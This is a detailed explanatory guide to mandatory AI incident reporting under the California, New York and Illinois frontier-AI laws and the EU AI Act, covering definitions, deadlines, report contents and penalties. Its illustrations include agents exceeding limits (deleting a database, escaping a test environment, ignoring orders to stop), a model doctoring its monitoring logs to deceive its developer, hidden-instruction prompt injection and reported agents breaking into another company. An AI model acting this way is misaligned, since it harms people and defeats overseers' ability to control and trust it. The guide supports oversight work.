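# Mandatory Incident Reporting and Cybersecurity Collaboration for AI Developers

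## What incident reporting is and how it came to apply to AI developers

Incident reporting is the practice of formally notifying a public authority when a product or activity has gone seriously wrong. Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers have long had to do this. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have now written similar rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The case for these rules is that developers see how their models behave in testing and in use, and governments mostly do not. Companies may also be reluctant to report serious incidents voluntarily, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, so legislators have made reporting mandatory.

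### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or behaved or was accessed in a way that could have caused harm. For example, a coding agent (an AI model that writes code and runs commands on a company's computers) might misread a request and delete the customer database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a similar real case, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, as well as a $25.6 million fraud in which AI played a part.

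If a permission check blocks the agent's delete command, the agent has made the same mistake, but nobody has lost anything. This is a near miss, which Wei and Heim also count as an incident.

A flaw is a weakness in a system, usually called a vulnerability in ordinary software, that exists whether or not anyone ever exploits it. For example, an AI agent that will obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page has a flaw from the day it is released. A loss-of-control incident is one in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set and nobody promptly stops it. This would include an agent under test that finds a way out of its closed environment onto the internet and works there for a weekend.

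These terms mean different things in different documents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines an "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* as requiring actual harm, so the blocked delete command would be an "AI hazard". Wei and Heim use "hazard" for the underlying condition of the system, which is closer to a flaw. The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission notes in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). What a company must report depends on the wording of the particular law, and the everyday meaning of "incident" is little help.

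"Loss of control" has the least settled meaning of these terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for an agreed definition in writing on AI, then in defense, aviation and nuclear power, found none, and proposed a new graded scale. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, reserves the phrase for scenarios in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it as a hypothetical state. Yet *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on a record of twenty-two cases. In twenty of them, the agent's environment failed to hold it back when it pushed against its limits. The causes developers named were tasks the agent could not complete and the lack of any way to stop safely.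 These accounts are compatible, because an agent that gets past the limits on a task is far from being a system that nobody can recover. But a reporting rule based on the Safety Report's definition would presumably miss most or all of those cases.

### Reporting, sharing and response

People also use "incident reporting" loosely to mean any flow of safety information out of a company. The most careful attempt to separate the different flows is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

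In the case of the deleted database, the engineers who cut off the agent's access and restore the backups are doing incident response. The developer is doing incident reporting when it files a notice with a public authority. If it had warned its competitors months earlier that this type of agent follows hidden instructions, that would have been information sharing.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
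|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of trouble | After a defined event, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among companies, researchers and governments | From the company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| What drives it | Trust between the participants | Usually a legal duty | The need to act at once |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

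The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that treat sharing information with peers and reporting to a regulator as one activity. If telling its peers about a worrying test result triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, a company will tell them less. If a mandate covers every anomaly, the authority receives so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and each company interprets the vague wording in its own way, so nobody can compare the results. The Forum would therefore leave lesser incidents and most near misses to voluntary channels. It also notes that a duty to report does not give anyone the staff or the plan to act on the reports.

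The Forum's preference for narrow triggers is unsurprising, since its members are the companies that would have to report. Arnold and Llerena want wider triggers. They argue that a government will hear about mass casualties without any report. One can agree with them about this and still keep the three activities separate.

### What a report is for

An incident report may bring help in time to stop ongoing harm, and it may let others learn from the failure. Regulators can use it to enforce rules, and the public can use it to find out what the technology has done. The European Commission lists similar aims for the AI Act: early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust.

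These purposes can conflict in a single case. Suppose that the coding agent deleted the database because it followed an instruction hidden in a web page, and that hundreds of other customers run the same agent. To prevent more harm, the developer should change the agent immediately. An investigator would want the developer to wait, because the change may destroy evidence of what went wrong. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the Commission's draft guidance favors preserving the evidence. A provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The Commission includes software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to watch for. Informing the authorities first resolves the conflict but delays the fix somewhat.

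The conflict between learning and enforcement is harder to settle. Engineers at other companies would learn most from a frank account of the failure, including any warnings that staff ignored, but lawyers who expect a fine will remove those details. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, note that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and suggest that policymakers may need to build separate ones. American aviation partly separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this scheme as a way of encouraging people to report.

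Publicity can also do harm, because a notice that explained the hidden-instruction trick in full would help attackers repeat it before the other customers had the fix.

Voluntary disclosure involves these tensions too. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let in outside investigators, but they agreed not to examine how well it had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. As a result, the public learned much more about the agents than about OpenAI.

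### Who takes part

The developer trains the model and usually knows most about how it works, but it may know much less about where the harm occurs, because other companies build products on the model and sell them. In the database case, the firm that packaged the agent might hold the only useful logs. The victim may be that firm's customer or, like Hugging Face, may have had no dealings with anyone involved.

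Outside researchers, who may work at universities, at non-profits or alone, find flaws by probing AI models. These flaws often affect more than one company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, can work on many language models besides the one they were made for. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer may therefore leave the others exposed.

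On the government side, a regulator receives reports and may have the power to investigate or fine, while a cybersecurity agency gets warnings to whoever can act on them. In the United States, that agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It receives reports of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities across the economy, not only those involving AI, and runs an orderly process for disclosing them.

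None of these parties has complete information. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which most reports came through one central system but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%.

### From proposal to law

Before governments took an interest, records of AI failures came mainly from public submissions and press coverage. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. It covered tangible harm from systems already in use, but not near misses or flaws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report the information that outsiders could not see.

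Under their scheme, only governments would receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about safeguards, risks and harms, expressly including near misses. A developer would receive this shared information only if it contributed reports of its own, which gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

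Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that reports could expose trade secrets, damage reputations and invite lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose safety test results might lead some developers to test less. They suggested anonymized reports for a voluntary scheme, along with a deposit that developers would get back in stages as they took part in good faith. For a compulsory scheme, they suggested protection from legal liability (a safe harbor), funding for the agencies that receive the reports, and penalties for misreporting.

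This proposal combines sharing and reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum later distinguished. The same information would inform a regulator and educate competitors. The proposal also leaves open exactly when a developer must report, which a law has to settle.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with large-scale adaptations of them.

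The definition of the incident is the interesting part. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", which meant, roughly, mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight, or something of comparable gravity. The harm itself did not have to happen. The increase in risk had to come about in one of these ways:

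- the model autonomously did something other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

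So SB 1047 would have made some near misses reportable by law, the category that the Forum would now mostly leave to voluntary sharing.

Reporting was a small part of the bill, which also required a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol and annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could create a "false sense of security". His message does not mention the reporting clause. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. On the same day, he announced that his administration had enlisted leading experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin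 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The working group that Newsom convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, reviving the idea of incident reporting under a medical term, adverse event reporting. The group recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and reviewing it regularly to widen it. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The group warned that overly broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put these recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it that year. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

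The EU had already legislated by then. Its AI Act of June 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Orrick, describes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) how obligations for many high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and credit, were postponed to 2 December 2027. The only other jurisdiction Wei and Heim could find in July 2025 with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI was China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of AI services to report illegal content to the government.

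New York and Illinois have since joined California, and the three states share a single definition of the incidents developers must report. It is much narrower than the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Arnold and Llerena count four categories in the shared definition, three of which require actual harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which a state official placed below the threshold of SB 53. He has a fair case, since SB 1047 listed a model acting other than at a user's request, but the breach would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

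## Reporting under the California, New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. On incident reporting, they differ mainly in how fast a company must report and to whom.

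Summaries of New York's RAISE Act written before spring 2026 are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which repealed the original article and replaced it with a version much closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version lacked "adequate specificity".

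### Does the law cover the company?

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications after the original run. A developer whose base model is slightly below the threshold can therefore exceed it while turning the model into a product. Because the laws apply once training begins, a company can have to report before it has released anything.

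Under these laws, a company that only builds on another firm's model is not a frontier developer. In the earlier case of the deleted database, the firm that packaged the agent would not have to report the event, even if it held the only useful logs. Any duty to report would fall on the developer of the underlying model, which might learn of the event late or not at all.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer of any size must report incidents, although CalMatters, a California news site, wrote that SB 53 targets only companies above that threshold. Its description does fit the duty to publish a safety framework, which applies only to large frontier developers. The penalty clauses in all three states also name only large frontier developers. A start-up below the threshold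 that used investors' money to train a big enough model and then concealed a critical safety incident would be breaking the law but would not face those fines.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would include any model on general sale in the United States. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

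A fixed compute figure can go out of date. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to advise by January 1, 2027, and each year after, on whether the definitions still identify the models and developers at the frontier.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois also forbid large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, even if no incident has occurred. The statement names the company's main owners and three contact people, and each state charges the companies a share of the cost of running the scheme. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, and both can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. New York has already opened its registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General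 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Is the event a critical safety incident?

The officer next compares the event with the definition of a critical safety incident, which, as Arnold and Llerena observe, is identical in the three laws. Any one of these is enough:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), if "death or bodily injury" results;
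2. harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", as defined below;
3. "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

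The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Theft of even the most capable model's weights does not count until someone is hurt as a result. If an agent escapes its test environment and operates on the internet for a weekend, injuring nobody and causing little damage, the incident is reportable only if it meets every part of the deception test.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading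 the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois list the same exclusions. Both exclude information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

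The thresholds produce some odd results. Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks a hospital group's network and causes $300 million of damage but no injuries. On the natural reading, this is not a materialized catastrophic risk, because the damage is under $1 billion. If one patient breaks an arm because a system failed, the event may become reportable as a loss of control causing bodily injury. The developer would then have to decide whether it had lost control of the agent, and the New York and Illinois definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means.

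Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If a model in everyday use inside the company altered its own monitoring logs to hide what it had done, the episode would seem to meet most of the test. The last condition, that the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may be unable to determine this without an investigation, even though the point of a report is to produce such information. Their objection is reasonable, and in practice the condition gives a reluctant company a plausible argument for not filing. A California official thinks the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition.

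### How soon, and to whom?

The California reporting section, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES links to the secure filing portal from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which is SB 53's formal title.

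New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes.

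Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) requires them to report both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's Attorney General.

A company that sells its model across the country will therefore have to meet a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. If its engineers form a reasonable belief at 5 p.m. on a Friday that an incident has occurred, the New York and Illinois reports are due at 5 p.m. on Monday, even if no one has found the cause. All three states let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, so an early report can be incomplete.

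All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency and need not be the office that takes ordinary reports. The statutes do not make clear whether this emergency notice replaces the ordinary report, so filing both is safer.

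| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
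| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual public-safety summary due | January 1, 2027 | January 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

A federal rule could replace these filings. California and New York may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer can then satisfy the state's reporting duty by declaring its intent to follow the federal standard and meeting it. New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer files it federally. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

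### What must the report contain?

The reporting form in each state covers four matters:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a frontier model.

A complete filing could be very short. A developer might write that on March 4, 2027, an agent built on its model kept changing the settings of hospital ventilators after staff had ordered it to stop, and that two patients were injured. The developer would add that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury and that no internal use was involved. The statutes do not require the developer to attach logs, explain the cause or describe the repair. Arnold and Llerena think this is far too little. They list what officials would want to know after a serious event, including how the company detected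 it, how long it took to stop it and whether there had been earlier warnings.

New York's requirements are the most likely to expand. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, allows DIGIT to adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would require independent audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models. Because the requirements may change, an officer filing in New York should check the current form each time.

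### Penalties and confidentiality

A large frontier developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for each later one. In those two states, the Attorney General brings the case, and the acts do not let private parties sue over violations.

The fine is for failing to report an incident, since having one is not in itself a violation. But a company that reports on time can still be penalized for breaking its own safety framework. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organization METR, point out that the commitments in a California framework are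 legally binding. If a company has promised to escalate suspected incidents within an hour and takes a week, it has broken its framework, even if it then files the report promptly. New York has a similar rule, and Illinois will require frameworks from January 1, 2028. Company lawyers may well respond to these rules by promising less in the frameworks.

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so the public cannot obtain them, but officials may share them within government. California and Illinois may send them to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the office that can sue the developer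 receives the report on the first day.

The public will get an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, does not yet show one as filed. CalMatters notes that readers will not learn which models were involved because the information is anonymized. Since most of the definition of an incident requires death, injury or enormous damage, the first report may also cover very few incidents.

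### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use their newest models inside the company before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. An incident involving an unreleased model is reportable on the same terms as any other. Even without an incident, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

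These summaries are due every three months. Under California's law, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, while a different schedule in New York or Illinois requires the state's agreement. The Illinois provision is in the same section as the safety framework duty, which starts in 2028, but the provision itself does not have that start date, so it presumably applies from January 2027.

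The word "any" means that a company must summarize the assessments it makes, but this clause does not require an assessment each quarter or set a minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this type gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously. The framework requirement is a partial safeguard. Under it, a large developer must publish how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must then do what it has published. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one would be hard to enforce.

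The states treat the summaries as more sensitive than incident reports and restrict which staff may see them. New York expressly lets its office send them to other government bodies. The corresponding clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, so a state agency that receives a worrying account of a model's behavior inside a company might not pass it on.

### Reports from the public and from employees

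Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, and California's portal accepts reports from both them and developers. Each state must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public. A hospital that believed an AI agent had injured a patient could therefore file a report, but the state would not have to read it.

Employees are better placed to know what a company has left out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from disclosing certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's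 activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

That list of protected recipients omits Cal OES, which receives the company's own reports, so an employee who wants to warn it has to rely on a more general rule. Kodama and Chen explain that another section of the Labor Code protects California-based employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. That covers a failure to report an incident or a false statement about risk, but it may not cover a danger that breaks no rule. They advise consulting a lawyer before making a disclosure, and many whistleblower lawyers offer a free first consultation.

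The Labor Code has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which is easy to confuse with the one for company reports. The version on FindLaw applies to any foundation model, not only those above 10^26 operations, and it includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage. This wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not expand what the company must report to Cal OES.

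Large developers in California and Illinois must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any whom the employee has accused. Illinois also protects disclosures to its emergency management agency, which fills the gap in California's list of protected recipients. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have only whatever protection other laws provide.

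## Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which covers companies that sell AI in Europe, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both can apply to a single event. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model and the tool illegally rejects older applicants, the start-up may have to report under Article 73 and the developer under Article 55.

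The two duties share a definition. Under Article 3(49), which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
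- serious harm to property or the environment.

Like most of the American definition, the EU definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, but much less of it. One serious injury is enough, even if nobody lost control of the model. If a chatbot's replies contributed to a user's suicide, the provider would probably have to report a serious incident in the EU but not in California, where the death would have to result from a loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

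### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The provider must also tell national authorities where appropriate.

The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can change that figure and can also designate individual models. According to its FAQ page, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation, and models on the market before the duty began on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

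The Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" gives compliance officers little guidance. More detail is in Commitment 9 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Companies that have not signed must still report serious incidents, and they must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

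#### Finding incidents and keeping records

Signatories have to look for incidents as well as respond to complaints. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that modify the model or build on it, how to report an incident to the developer or the authorities. Developers are therefore less likely to miss an incident than under the American laws, which are weak on this point.

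Companies need to keep records before an incident happens. If a company deletes its agents' logs after thirty days and learns of an incident six weeks after it happened, it can no longer reconstruct the events. Samwald and colleagues warn of this loss. Signatories commit to tracking relevant information in advance and must keep their documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later.

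#### What the report contains

Commitment 9 lists nine items, which the company must supply to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
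8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected with the incident, including data on near misses.

The initial report covers only items 1 to 7. If the company does not yet have some of this information, it must say so in the report. Even the initial report is much more detailed than the American states' form. The root cause analysis comes later, which is sensible because a company can rarely explain a model's behavior within a few days.

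The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information in the Code, and a company can use it to show compliance with Article 55. MLex noted in *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) that the Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent.

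#### Deadlines

The time allowed for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

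The reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be later than when it hears of the incident. If a provider reads on Monday about an attack on a water utility and discovers on Thursday that the attacker's agent ran on its model, the period begins on Thursday. This is fair to a provider that had no way of knowing sooner, but it also rewards one that investigates slowly. The duty to look for incidents is the main protection against that.

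The deadlines apply even without proof that a company's model caused the harm, as long as the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The Code attaches no percentage to this phrase, so the company has to judge the evidence. If a hospital patient died after an agent switched off an alarm, and the logs show the command, the company should report before a coroner has ruled on the cause of death. It would not be enough that the hospital used the model somewhere in the building.

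After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

Suppose the attack on the water utility destroyed the pumps and the provider learned of its model's role on 1 March. The initial report would be due by 3 March. If the provider filed it that day, the first update would be due by 31 March and the second by 28 April. If the provider resolved the incident on 30 April, it would have until 29 June to file the final report. The Code permits late initial reports only in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider may cover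 them in one set of reports, but the deadlines for the earliest incident still apply.

The Code's five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not one of the four outcomes that define a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act. The Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the company could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred. The better reading is that a signatory should still report the theft, because the Code expressly names the exfiltration of weights.

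#### Admissions, near misses and fines

Signatories "recognise" that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. That caution is justified because the statement does not give a company immunity, and a root cause analysis showing that the company ignored its own safeguards could still be evidence against it. A voluntary code also cannot stop a victim from suing.

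The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, and must reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that those risks are unacceptable. The AI Office gets access to any updated framework, along with a log explaining the changes, so it may learn of a near miss indirectly. Otherwise it will mostly learn of near misses through item 9, after a related incident has done harm.

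The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the American states can impose for each violation. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

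### Article 73 and high-risk systems

*Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one.

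Article 73 generally gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits resemble those in the Code, but Article 73 has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches and sets a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The period can also begin when the deployer, the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

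The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. For the hiring tool, that could include a national equality body.

Article 73 requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only infringements of fundamental rights. It treats medical devices in the same way. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the example of a critical infrastructure operator under the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, who would report a breakdown under the sector's own rules.

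#### The draft guidance

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September 2025. No final version appears to have followed, so the draft shows providers how the Commission reads the law but should not be treated as settled. The draft also addresses practical questions that the Act leaves open. For example, according to the law firm Freshfields, a provider should use the deployer's business location if the exact location of an incident is unknown.

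The European Commission expressly excludes reports under Article 55 from the draft's scope, so a developer of general-purpose models should work from the Code and the November 2025 template.

#### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, delaying Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections classify systems as high-risk and set most of the requirements for them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not affect Article 55.

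Whether Article 73 applies yet is less clear. It belongs to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so formally it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. A provider with a system already in use should still prepare, because if it significantly changes the system's design after that date, the duty will apply with no further transition period.

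The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company or corporate group that develops both a model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. A large developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds one on the same model would report to a national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products, for which developers still report to national authorities.

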